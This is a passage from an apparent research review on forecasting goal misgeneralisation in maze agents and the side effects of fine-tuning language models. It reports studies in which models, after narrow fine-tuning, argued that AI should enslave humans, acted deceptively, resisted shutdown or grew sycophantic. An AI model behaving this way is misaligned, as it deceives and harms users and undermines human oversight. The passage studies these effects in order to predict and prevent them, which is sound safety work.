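Here *w* and *v* are the candidates' weights before anyone has seen the behaviour. A popular model of an agent pursuing *R* makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to e raised to its total reward under *R*, so high-reward trajectories are much more likely. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if, in the new environment, it earns little of the intended reward and *A*(*τ*) is greater than *D*(*τ*) on average over the trajectories it produces. To find which goal the agent seems to have, one multiplies each *w*(*R*) by the probability that an agent pursuing *R* would have produced *τ*, and compares the results.

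A test of the definition used a small grid with the reward on one square. One policy reliably went to where the goal had been in training, even though the goal had moved, and its calculated probability of being an agent was 0.9999. Another policy had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else, and its probability was 0.07. The definition therefore classed the first as goal misgeneralisation and the second as capability failure, as intended.

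However, *τ* has to come from the new environment, so researchers can use the definition to diagnose goal misgeneralisation only after an agent has acted there. The diagnosis also depends on the weights. In the corridor, "always move right" could be listed as a device that follows a rule and ignores everything, or as an agent pursuing square 5. Langosco and colleagues concede that useful weights are generally hard to choose and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

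Many rewards fit an agent's behaviour, even when there is plenty of it to observe. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell observed in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the problem gets worse if the observer cannot assume that the agent is competent. An agent that maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that minimises the negative of that reward, and an observer who prefers simple explanations still cannot tell which of the two they are observing.

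Some of this ambiguity is harmless to a forecaster. Langosco and colleagues borrow a distinction that Amin and Singh drew in 2016 for the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour. Some rewards are indistinguishable because one is a rescaled copy of the other. An agent that gets 10 points for a coin will act the same everywhere as one that gets 20, so a forecaster can assume either. Other rewards agree on all the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different actions in other situations. Only this second kind of ambiguity can make a forecast wrong, and observing the agent in new situations can reduce it.

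The level with the passable wall was such a situation. "Move right" and "move to the wall" both described every run the researchers had watched, but they implied different behaviour on this level, which no agent had yet played, and only "move right" matched what happened there. A label is useful if it predicts behaviour that nobody has seen, and an observer can use it without settling whether the network "really" has a goal. The formal definition needs behaviour from the new setting, but most definitions of events also depend on observing what happened. Seismologists compute an earthquake's magnitude from the shaking it caused, and they can still estimate beforehand how likely a large one is. The objection does rule out counting a label as a success because it fits the runs that suggested it.

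### Failures that people proposed in advance

Hindsight bias is the tendency to feel, after learning an outcome, that one would have expected it. It makes people's memories of what they expected nearly worthless as evidence here. Only forecasts made before the result are of much use, and some such forecasts exist.

The oldest warning is the general one, that trained systems could turn out to pursue something other than their training objective. According to Langosco and colleagues, public discussion of such failures goes back at least to 2016, when Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano both wrote about them. That was six years before the first experimental demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning. The forecast was correct, but it was of the weakest kind. It is consistent with Yudkowsky's pessimism about predicting details, because one can foresee that a system will pursue the wrong goal without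 foreseeing which goal that will be.

Two of the 2022 experiments had more specific predecessors. The maze with cheese in a fixed corner implemented an idea that Evan Hubinger had published in 2020, and Barnett had suggested the game of keys and chests in 2019. Both had described the environment and how it might mislead an agent before any agents were trained. When Langosco and colleagues ran the experiments, the agents in the maze went to the corner, and those in the game hoarded keys. This is hard to reconcile with the view that such failures make sense only in retrospect.

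These forecasts deserve only partial credit, though, because Hubinger and Barnett were looking for settings in which a failure would show up clearly. They could choose a proxy first, then design a game in which it matched the intended goal during training but not afterwards. Someone assessing a real product has to work in the other direction, starting with a fixed training environment and finding which of its many regularities the agent might learn as a proxy.

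People who suggest an experiment also usually don't say how likely they think the failure is. If Barnett had thought key-hoarding was 30 percent likely, we would judge his forecast differently than if he had thought it 95 percent likely. Successful demonstrations of failure are also more likely to be published and repeated than experiments in which the agent learns the intended goal. To measure how well people predict failures, researchers would need to list environments with a stated probability of failure for each, include some where the forecaster expects no failure, and publish every result.

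### A questionnaire about a mouse

In 2023 a research team came closer to that standard with a single agent. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Alex Turner announced that his team had finished the first phase of its experiments on one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. He asked readers to post predictions before he published the results, which he wrote was meant to reduce "self-delusion from hindsight bias". The team had recorded its own predictions during the project for the same reason. Turner also promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive.

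The agent was a mouse that started in the bottom left corner of a maze. In training, the cheese appeared at random within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right, and the mouse learned to reach it reliably. Readers had to predict what the mouse would do when the cheese was elsewhere, and which features of a maze would make it more likely to reach the cheese. The informative mazes contain a fork where the mouse must choose between the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner.

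Turner, Grietzer and colleagues published the results in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), and Peli Grietzer reworked the statistics in a follow-up a few weeks later. In the first analysis the mouse reached the cheese in 69.1 percent of the mazes with a fork. Several of the posted forecasts were specific enough to compare with the two analyses:

| Posted forecast | What the team found |
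|---|---|
| The mouse heads for the top right but turns to the cheese when it is near | Broadly right |
| It takes the cheese less often the farther the cheese lies from the top right region | Right, and the strongest influence of all |
| Beyond some distance from the cheese, its interest drops off sharply (two answers) | The effects of distance were fairly smooth, with no threshold |
| Straight-line distance to the cheese matters, walking distance does not | Walking distance clearly mattered, and the evidence for straight-line distance was weak |
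| It takes the cheese more often when the fork is close to the top right corner (35 percent likely) | No reliable effect |

The forecasters predicted the general character of the behaviour well, but its exact form less well. Several understood that the mouse would be drawn to some extent to both the corner and the cheese, and that the training region would matter. Two thought a rule like "within five squares, go to the cheese" was natural, but the agent hadn't learned that rule.

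One respondent answered the detailed questions with percentages, so those answers can be roughly scored. Grietzer's follow-up settles three of the questions fairly clearly. The respondent gave a 90 percent chance that the straight-line distance between cheese and corner had an influence, and 73 percent that the walking distance from the fork to the cheese did. Both influences were real. The respondent gave 35 percent to the fork's closeness to the corner, which had no real influence. The Brier score for the three answers is 0.07, compared with 0.25 for answering 50 percent each time. That is a good score, but three related questions are far too few to establish skill.

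Turner's team did less well on the last of these questions. They expected the mouse to go for the cheese more often when the fork was near the corner, because such mazes resemble the ones in training. Their first analysis showed the opposite effect, which they could not explain, and Grietzer later concluded that it was a statistical artefact. Turner had also predicted, before the project began, that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter even after allowing for walking distance. The first analysis seemed to support this, but in a second batch of 10,000 runs, including straight-line distance did not make the predictions more accurate.

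The team's other, more instructive mistake was to dismiss as exceptions the mazes where the mouse pursued neither the cheese nor the corner. They had expected it to have one goal for each, and only later decided that its goals were more complex. This is the danger described in the argument about labels. Because the two labels fitted most runs, the researchers stopped paying attention to the rest.

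Four respondents put the chance that the agent had a single objective at 10 percent or less, in line with what the team inferred. A fifth put it at 80 percent, but may have answered after the results came out. Another question asked for the chance that the team "will conclude" that the policy combines at least two sub-policies. One respondent entered "conclude what you want" instead of a number. The objection was fair, because the answer depended both on the mouse and on how the team chose to describe its findings.

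The exercise was easier than it looks because Turner had linked to the original paper, which already reported that agents trained with the cheese near the corner often kept heading for the corner. Respondents only had to predict what form the failure would take. One had also discussed the results with the team beforehand. Two people predicted low success rates for cheese in particular parts of the maze, but the published overall rate can't be used to score those predictions because it doesn't separate the parts. The questionnaire did not ask for the overall rate.

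Watching the agent first helped a lot in predicting its failures. Grietzer used a formula with three distances as inputs to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese, and it was right in 82.4 percent of cases in mazes he had not used to fit it. Always answering "yes" would have been right in 71.4 percent of those cases, so the formula removed nearly two-fifths of the errors. But it needed thousands of recorded runs in mazes with the cheese in new places, which someone with only the training plan would not have had.

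A reader of the questionnaire suggested that forecasters also write down what they would expect if their main assumption were true and what they would expect if it were false. Otherwise, forecasters whose prediction is wrong can easily blame a minor assumption and keep the main one.

### A failure that researchers did not expect

The clearest surprise in this field came from fine-tuning language models, a common practice in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

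In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on similar tasks, as one would expect, but it also gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of selected questions on other subjects. The original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50 percent with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker recent models hardly showed the effect. They regard this as different from goal misgeneralisation, because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and doesn't serve any particular goal, but it still shows narrow training having broad, unintended consequences.

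Betley and colleagues call their finding "a coincidental discovery" in their conference slides, where they trace it to an earlier project on whether models are aware of the behaviours they have learned. When they asked a model fine-tuned on insecure code whether it was aligned with human values, it answered "No". In the supplement to the 2026 article, they write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour.

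The researchers' own surprise is perhaps weak evidence that others would not have expected the result, but they also ran a small survey. Owain Evans, who led the work, told 80,000 Hours that they asked people to predict the result without revealing that they already had it. The respondents did not expect it. Evans also knew of no theoretical model or conceptual argument that would have implied it. Because the respondents didn't know the outcome, hindsight could not bias their answers, so even a small survey is better evidence than later claims to have seen the result coming.

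In hindsight, the explanation looks simple. Six thousand examples of an assistant quietly sabotaging its user's code fit both the rule "write insecure code" and the rule "harm the user". A control experiment supports this reading, because the broad misalignment did not appear when the user in the examples asked for insecure code, say for teaching purposes. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites an argument about inductive bias by Soligo and colleagues, who say that models learn the broad solution because the training algorithm finds it more easily than the narrow one. Anyone could have listed the two rules in 2024, but the survey suggests that people either didn't think of the second one or didn't believe that training would favour it.

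The sceptics are right that the explanation came after the failure in this case, but that doesn't make it empty, because it can be tested on cases it was not built to explain. One account, from Soligo and colleagues (2025), was that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets all shift in nearly the same internal direction. A direction is a pattern in the activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a text. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this account on further datasets. Bad medical advice and risky financial advice did produce similar directions in one model, with an average similarity of 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But the account failed on insecure code, whose direction had a similarity of only −0.04 to that of medical advice. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained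 on bad medical advice made it more misaligned, not less.

Li and colleagues then proposed a measure that anyone can compute before fine-tuning. They ran the unmodified model on the fine-tuning prompts and averaged its activations, then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, another language model rated the answers to the test prompts from 0 to 100 for evil. Answers to prompts closer to the fine-tuning data tended to be rated more evil. The rank correlation between distance and evil rating averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, against −0.07 for the same models without fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues likewise found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026).

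The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well the method would have done as a real forecast. Li and colleagues report the result for the network layer with the best correlation, which they could identify only after they had the outcomes, although many other layers also showed the pattern. They averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise in single answers, and the rating model agreed only moderately with a human (a correlation of 0.60). In three of the four datasets, all but insecure code, the prompts closest to the training data were also the most open-ended, so part of the effect may come from the freedom that such prompts allow.

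Changing the fine-tuning data tests more directly whether resemblance matters. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by 52.5 percent on average across the models and datasets they tested.

The distance measure also only ranks prompts by how strongly they will bring out a problem, assuming that the fine-tuning data will cause one. Before the discovery, people had failed to predict that there would be a problem at all. If someone had computed the measure for the insecure-code dataset before anyone knew of the effect, they would have had a list of the questions most worth asking the new model, but no reason to expect alarming answers.

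## Can a forecast be computed from the training history?

People made most of the forecasts described so far by thinking about an environment and writing down what they expected. Someone planning a training run would rather have a calculation that takes the planned training stages and gives the probability of each behaviour in a new setting. Brown and Young built one for small maze agents, whose training histories are simple enough that a reader can work out by hand how an early goal affects a later one.

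### Training on one object, testing on two

During training, an agent saw an image of an 8 × 8 maze containing a goal object, such as a red cross. It earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each move that did not reach it, and an episode lasted at most 200 moves. The 12 goal objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects. This gave 108 agents. Another 190 agents had training histories that included distractors (objects that earn no reward), for a total of 298.

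The test mazes contained two objects. A new colour, green, and two new shapes brought the number of possible objects to 24, which made 276 pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither. The training reward did not determine most of these choices, since an agent that trained with a single object in every maze had never had to choose between two.

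Even so, the agents' choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and assumed that the difference between two scores determines how often the agent chooses one object over the other. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Excluding near ties, the scores identified the object that the agent chose more often in 89.7 percent of the held-out pairs, so an agent's "preferences" in these mazes can be used to predict choices that nobody has yet observed.

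The preferences depended on the training history in several ways:

- Some features counted for more than others. An agent trained on a red cross mainly went for crosses, whereas an agent trained on a red diamond mainly went for red things.
- Early goals persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage gave it no reason to.
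- A repeated feature grew stronger and held back new ones. If an agent had already learned to pursue a red object of another shape, training it on a red cross mostly strengthened its preference for red. It valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross.

The order of the stages could therefore matter a good deal when the two goals shared a feature, but it made little difference otherwise.

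### Latent policy gradients

The forecasting method, which Brown and Young call latent policy gradients, simulates training with ten changing numbers in place of the agent's 4.8 million. It describes an object by a list *φ* of ten zeros and ones, with one place for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and zeros elsewhere. A second list, *w*, holds the ten latent variables, which stand for what the simulated agent has learned so far. The saliency matrix *S* is a table that converts them into values for the features. An object's value is then

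*v* = *φ* · *Sw*,

which simply adds the value of its colour to the value of its shape.

The preference function turns values into choices. If objects A and B are both in the maze, the probability that the agent reaches A first is

exp *v*(A) / [exp *v*(A) + exp *v*(B) + 1].

The 1 stands for reaching neither object, which has a value of 0. In a training maze with only the goal, the term for B disappears, and the probability *p* of reaching the goal is exp *v* / (exp *v* + 1).

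To simulate a training stage, the method changes *w* in small steps, each in the direction that most increases

*J* = *p* + *τh*(*p*), where *h*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

The first term favours reaching the goal, as the real reward does. By itself it would push the goal's value up without limit. The second term is largest when *p* is one half, so it works against certainty, and the number *τ* sets how strongly. The slope of *J* with respect to *w* is

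(1 − *τv*) *p*(1 − *p*) *S*ᵀ*φ*,

where *S*ᵀ is *S* with its rows and columns swapped. Training on a goal therefore moves *w* only along the direction *S*ᵀ*φ*, and it stops when *v* reaches 1/*τ*, because the first bracket is then zero. If a stage of training gets that far, its result is

*w*(new) = *w*(old) + [(1/*τ* − *v*(old)) / ‖*S*ᵀ*φ*‖²] *S*ᵀ*φ*.

Here *v*(old) is the goal's value before the stage began, and ‖*S*ᵀ*φ*‖² is the sum of the squared entries of *S*ᵀ*φ*. The update is a projection that moves *w* the shortest distance to a point where the goal's value is 1/*τ*, and the next stage starts from there. The size of the move depends on the shortfall, 1/*τ* − *v*(old), so an agent has less to learn about a goal that resembles an old one.

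The researchers simulated 100 small steps per stage, so the projection formula approximates their method. A distractor adds a second direction to the steps because the simulated agent also learns to value the distractor less.

### An old goal that survives retraining

An invented example with three features (cross, red and ring) shows how the formula produces the patterns above. Let *S* multiply cross by 2, red by 1 and ring by 2, with no effects between features. Let 1/*τ* be 5, and let *w* start at zero.

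The first goal is a red cross, so *φ* = (1, 1, 0) and *S*ᵀ*φ* = (2, 1, 0), whose squared entries add up to 5. The goal's current value is 0, so the shortfall is 5, and *w* moves by 5/5 = 1 times (2, 1, 0), which makes it (2, 1, 0). Applying *S* again gives values of 4 for cross and 1 for red, which add up to the required 5 for the red cross.

The second goal is a red ring, with *φ* = (0, 1, 1) and *S*ᵀ*φ* = (0, 1, 2). It is already worth 1 because it is red, so the shortfall is only 4. Dividing by 5 gives 0.8, and *w* becomes (2, 1.8, 1.6). The last column of this table shows the result without the first stage.

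| Value of | After red cross | After red cross, then red ring | After red ring only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Red | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Ring | 0 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Red cross | 5 | 5.8 | 1 |
| Red ring | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Cross keeps its value because the second stage doesn't change it. Red gains value from being rewarded twice, and ring ends up with 3.2 rather than 4 because red supplied part of the value the new goal needed. Red's extra value also raises the value of the red cross, which is now 5.8, compared with 5 for the red ring. In a maze with both, the agent goes to the red cross with probability exp 5.8 / (exp 5.8 + exp 5 + 1), or about 69 percent. A forecaster who looked only at the most recent training would have predicted the red ring.

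If the order of the stages is swapped, the preference also reverses, and the agent chooses the red ring 69 percent of the time. If the second goal were a blue ring, with blue as salient as red, the two goals would have nothing in common. Both would be worth 5, and the agent would choose evenly between them. Retraining an agent on a goal that resembles the old one can therefore leave it more likely to choose the old goal than retraining it on an unrelated goal would.

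### How accurate were the predictions?

Theory does not determine the formula's values for *S*, *τ* and the starting level of *w*, so Brown and Young fitted them to the observed choices. There are 57 fitted numbers in total, shared by all the agents. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between observed and predicted frequencies, which is zero for a perfect prediction. The table compares their model with simpler versions. The second column gives the loss on training histories left out of the fitting, and the third gives the loss on two-stage agents when the fitting used only one-stage agents.

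| Model | Held-out histories | Fitted to one stage, tested on two |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| No effects between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Equal probabilities are an easy baseline to beat. The model that uses only the last stage is a harder one, because many people would make that forecast, and the full model clearly beats it. Including the order of the stages barely improves the forecast on held-out histories (0.153 against 0.155) and helps somewhat more in the harder test. The order had a real effect but explained little of the overall variation, and Brown and Young suspect that their model does not fully capture that effect.

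The transfer from one stage to two is the most useful result for a forecaster, because someone could in principle study short training runs that take little compute and forecast the results of longer ones. The data used to fit the model included no agent that trained on two goals in sequence, yet the model's loss was about half that of the equal-probability forecast. The model also transferred from training without distractors to training with them, with a loss of 0.154.

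When the researchers fitted the model to all the data, its loss was 0.151. They also chose feature values freely for each agent, which gave a loss of 0.125. No forecast from the training history could have a lower loss than this if an object's value is the sum of its features' values, so the model achieved nearly nine-tenths of the possible improvement over equal probabilities. In 87.7 percent of clear cases, the model correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often. This fell to 79.0 percent when the researchers excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Both percentages are probably slightly too high because they come from data used in the fitting.

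The fitted numbers also show that "these agents follow shape" is too crude a forecast. Multiplying *S* by *S*ᵀ gives a strength for each feature: 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for ring and plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. Three of the four training shapes are stronger than any colour, but diamond is weaker than red or blue. If *w* starts at zero, these figures imply that shape makes up about two-thirds of the value of a red cross and less than half the value of a red diamond. Black may be weak because the maze walls are also black.

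In the older gem experiment, by contrast, colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young attribute their result to the known tendency of convolutional networks to classify images by shape. These networks are a standard design for processing images, and the agents in the gem experiment used them too, so this tendency can't be the full explanation. A forecaster who used the saliencies from one maze game to predict the other would have got the main preference backwards.

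The method has other limitations. All the agents had the same architecture, learned by the same algorithm in the same kind of maze, and had at most two stages of training. Each training history was run with only one random seed. Brown and Young argue that the many similar histories partly make up for this, but only repeated runs of the same history could show how much of the remaining error is due to chance. The model also assumes that colour and shape contribute separately to an object's value. That suits objects defined by a colour and a shape, but a goal such as "do what the user would approve of" has no obvious list of separable features.

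Most importantly, the 57 numbers came from observing similar agents in the same kind of test that the method is meant to predict. For example, no agent had a circle as its training goal, and the model's entry for circles comes from agents choosing between circles and other objects. Without such observations, a forecaster would have the equations but not the numbers to put in them.

### Forecasting the effects of fine-tuning

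Language-model developers cannot train hundreds of frontier models from scratch to fit a saliency matrix, but they can repeat fine-tuning many times because it takes much less compute. Forecasts could also help them catch harmful side effects of training data before deployment. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a dataset that Anthropic used to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills. Anthropic found only after deployment that the dataset had also made the model more dishonest.

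One approach uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how researchers find one. They prompt a model to show a trait, such as being evil, and then prompt it to suppress the trait. The difference between the model's activations in the two cases is the persona vector, a direction inside the network. Such a direction could help with forecasting because, according to the paper, fine-tuning can have roughly the effect of adding a fixed vector to the model's activations every time it runs. If that vector points along the "evil" direction, the model's answers on many unrelated subjects will change together.

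Researchers screen a dataset by running it through the unmodified model and measuring how far the model's activations lie along each direction. *Knowingly Wrong* applied this method to two sets of training texts that taught the same seven false facts in different ways. Of eight persona directions, only sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user, separated the two sets for every fact. Texts written in another style might not give the same signal, according to the paper. A more serious limit is that the screen covers only traits chosen beforehand, so it cannot flag a dataset whose harm nobody anticipated.

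*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that data causing larger shifts in a model's activations along the evil direction also led to more evil behaviour after fine-tuning. Text written in the voice of an evil character caused larger shifts than merely incorrect advice. This supports the idea behind persona vectors, but the measurement compares the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's, so it can't be made before training.

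Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to simulate fine-tuning without doing it. They ran the training examples through the unmodified model and averaged the activations at the last word or word fragment of each example. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions, such as what its favourite animal was. Their datasets carried hidden preferences. People and language models had removed every example with a visible connection to the preferred thing, yet fine-tuning on the rest could still change what the model said it liked. These are the results for the model Qwen3-14B, as the percentage of answers that named each favourite:

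| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two predictions are close. The Reagan prediction has the right direction but misses almost all of the change, and the New York prediction has the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary data without the hidden preference also nearly eliminated New York, so the fall had little to do with the preference. Even the close predictions are less impressive than they look, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and reported the best result. A forecaster who had not fine-tuned the model would not know which multiple to choose.

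They also predicted how often the model would give unsafe answers after training on four other datasets. The method correctly predicted that the rate would rise from 40.75 percent in all four cases, but it predicted the two largest rises for the datasets that produced the two smallest. For one dataset, subtracting the average from the activations raised the rate of unsafe answers about as much as adding it did, which suggests that part of the effect came simply from disturbing the model. The method's clear advantage is speed, since it took 449 seconds of processor time for the panda dataset, while fine-tuning took 2,519.

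Work on preference data, which consist of pairs of answers with the better one labelled, has found much higher correlations. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They grouped related features and measured which groups were more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. Then they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data and compared its answers before and after. The changes predicted from the data matched the observed ones with an *R*² of 0.9.

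Some of these changes worried the researchers. The data favoured answers that complied with unsafe requests, and the trained model did refuse less often. The researchers also looked for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, where the match was weaker (*R*² = 0.58). For example, they found that the model learned from the data to go along with users' speculative ideas about physics. Such clusters of prompts often made up only about 0.1 percent of the data, so a developer reading a random sample would be unlikely to notice them.

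However, Bhalla and colleagues measured the changes in features on prompts from the same dataset. The *R*² of 0.9 therefore applies to predicting what a model will learn to do in situations like those in training. Goal misgeneralisation concerns different situations, and the results on the hidden-preference datasets show that prediction can be much harder when the tested behaviour is not visible in the training examples.

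### Reading the data instead of the network

A forecaster without access to a model's activations can still read the training data. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests such forecasts with more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a particular failure, such as deception or sycophancy. The answer is yes if the model chooses the misaligned option in multiple-choice questions significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and the increase is larger than harmless fine-tuning usually causes. The test covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. To imitate the problem that developers face, the researchers reserved the five most capable models, and datasets new to the forecasting method, for the final evaluation.

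Forecasters were scored partly by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen case in which the failure appeared as riskier than one in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5. Seventeen leading language models, asked directly for a forecast, scored between 0.48 and 0.65. When the target models forecast their own behaviour, they scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing.

Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the task into parts. One language model examines the dataset and reports any corrupting patterns. A second step scores how coherently the data push towards each of the 16 failures and uses the highest score to measure how corrupting the dataset is in general. A simple statistical model combines these scores with how often the failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the target model already chooses the misaligned answer. This method reached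 an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. About 22 percent of the test cases were failures, so always forecasting 0.22 would have given a Brier score of 0.172. The method reduced that error by a little over a fifth.

When the researchers gave the same numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol and asked it to combine them, it ranked the datasets by risk almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785. But its estimates of the probability of failure had a Brier score of 0.206, which is worse than always answering 0.22.

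The method is also less able to predict specific failures than the format of the questions suggests. The statistical model relies almost entirely on the more general of the two scores taken from the data. It has mostly learned that a corrupting dataset tends to cause several failures and that some failures are common. This helps in deciding which datasets to inspect, but is less useful for predicting which failure a given dataset will cause. A developer's real data might also be harder to judge, because many of the datasets were built to teach a particular failure and each contained about 1,000 examples.

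Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real collection of conversations. Models trained on the remaining data usually gave fewer misaligned answers to the multiple-choice questions. In long automated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Data chosen to defeat the forecaster

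Ye and colleagues looked for datasets whose effects are hard to predict. They chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, recommending drunk driving and acting distressed, and used automated search to find small fine-tuning datasets that caused them. The search favoured datasets that looked ordinary and whose effects language models failed to predict. It produced 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each. One consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

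Machine-learning researchers read some of these datasets and chose which of the eight behaviours they expected each to cause. The 21 who passed an attention check were right in 63 percent of 168 attempts. Many datasets caused several of the behaviours, so random guessing would have been right half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86 percent of attempts.

As with Finley's tornado forecasts, these results should be compared with those of a forecaster who always gives the same answer. In the study, 67 percent of the datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown. Always predicting that increase, without reading the datasets, would have been slightly more accurate than the human experts. GPT-5.6 Sol also gave this answer often, but it did have real skill. It named the behaviour that the search had targeted in 57 percent of attempts, compared with 21 percent for the researchers and 12.5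 percent for guessing.

These figures are weak evidence of how well people would judge typical training data, because the search was designed to select datasets that were difficult to judge. They do show that data can look harmless to an expert and still have one of these effects. In most cases the effect came from the data rather than from a peculiarity of one model, since 72 percent of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models that Ye and colleagues tried. Among the datasets whose effects no language model had guessed, 53 percent had the same effect on all five.

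### The same data with different results

A forecast from the training data alone assumes that the details of training matter little. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* provides some experimental support for this assumption. In most cases, misalignment grew as the model fitted its training data more closely, and changing the learning rate schedule made little difference.

The choice of fine-tuning method can also change the outcome. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses a finding by Drake and Eberstadt that training a large model on insecure code activated a misaligned persona when they used low-rank adaptation, but not when they used full fine-tuning on the same data. Low-rank adaptation trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original network unchanged. A forecast based only on the model and the dataset can't be right about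 both cases, because it would predict the same result for each.

Small features of the text can also change the outcome. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. The apparent cure was largely due to a difference in length between the answers in the good and bad examples, which someone reading the data for its content would probably have missed. After the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could again push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

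Training the same model on the same data with the same method can produce different results. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the same model a second time on some of their datasets, and in some cases the side effect did not reappear.

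## Can examining a trained agent reveal its goal?

Once training is finished, a forecaster can examine the agent itself instead of guessing which of several policies the training produced. Whatever makes the agent run past a moved coin is somewhere in its network's weights. If part of the network represents the agent's goal, researchers could read that goal before the agent does any harm, including in a large model that its developers train only once.

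Researchers who find something recognisable inside a network still need to show that it controls the agent's choices, and that it will keep doing so in situations they have not examined. The network may represent a coin, for example, even if the agent is not pursuing it. An agent can also behave consistently without representing any goal at all.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The mouse from Turner's questionnaire is the classic case. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, describes both the mouse's behaviour and the inside of its network, which has 3.5 million adjustable numbers.

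Grietzer's formula used three distances in the maze, and nothing from inside the network, to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. These were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner, and the walking and straight-line distances from the fork to the cheese. The researchers fitted the formula to mazes in which the cheese had already been moved, so it can predict an observed failure in similar mazes but does not forecast that failure from training alone.

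About halfway through the network, the picture of the maze has become 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. The researchers inspected these channels by eye and found 11 with high values at the position of the cheese. To check whether the network used them, they ran it on one maze but replaced those 11 channels with the same channels from another maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in only 11 percent. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly through the cheese's location, but they seem to carry some other information too, because replacing them sometimes changed the move even when the location was the same.

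When the researchers raised just one of the 32,768 numbers in these grids, the mouse often went towards the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so the network probably also tracks cheese in ways that Mini and colleagues did not find.

All this is good evidence that the network represents the cheese's location and uses it, but it is a poor predictor of where the mouse will go. Someone who had found the channels in training mazes and concluded that the mouse's goal was cheese would have predicted that it would always go to the cheese, and would have been wrong in about three out of ten mazes with a fork. When the researchers copied in grids from a maze where the cheese lay far from the top right, the mouse ignored the location those grids indicated, just as it often ignores real cheese there. The mouse's choice also depends on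 how much weight the rest of the network gives to the cheese's location.

### Labelling a channel

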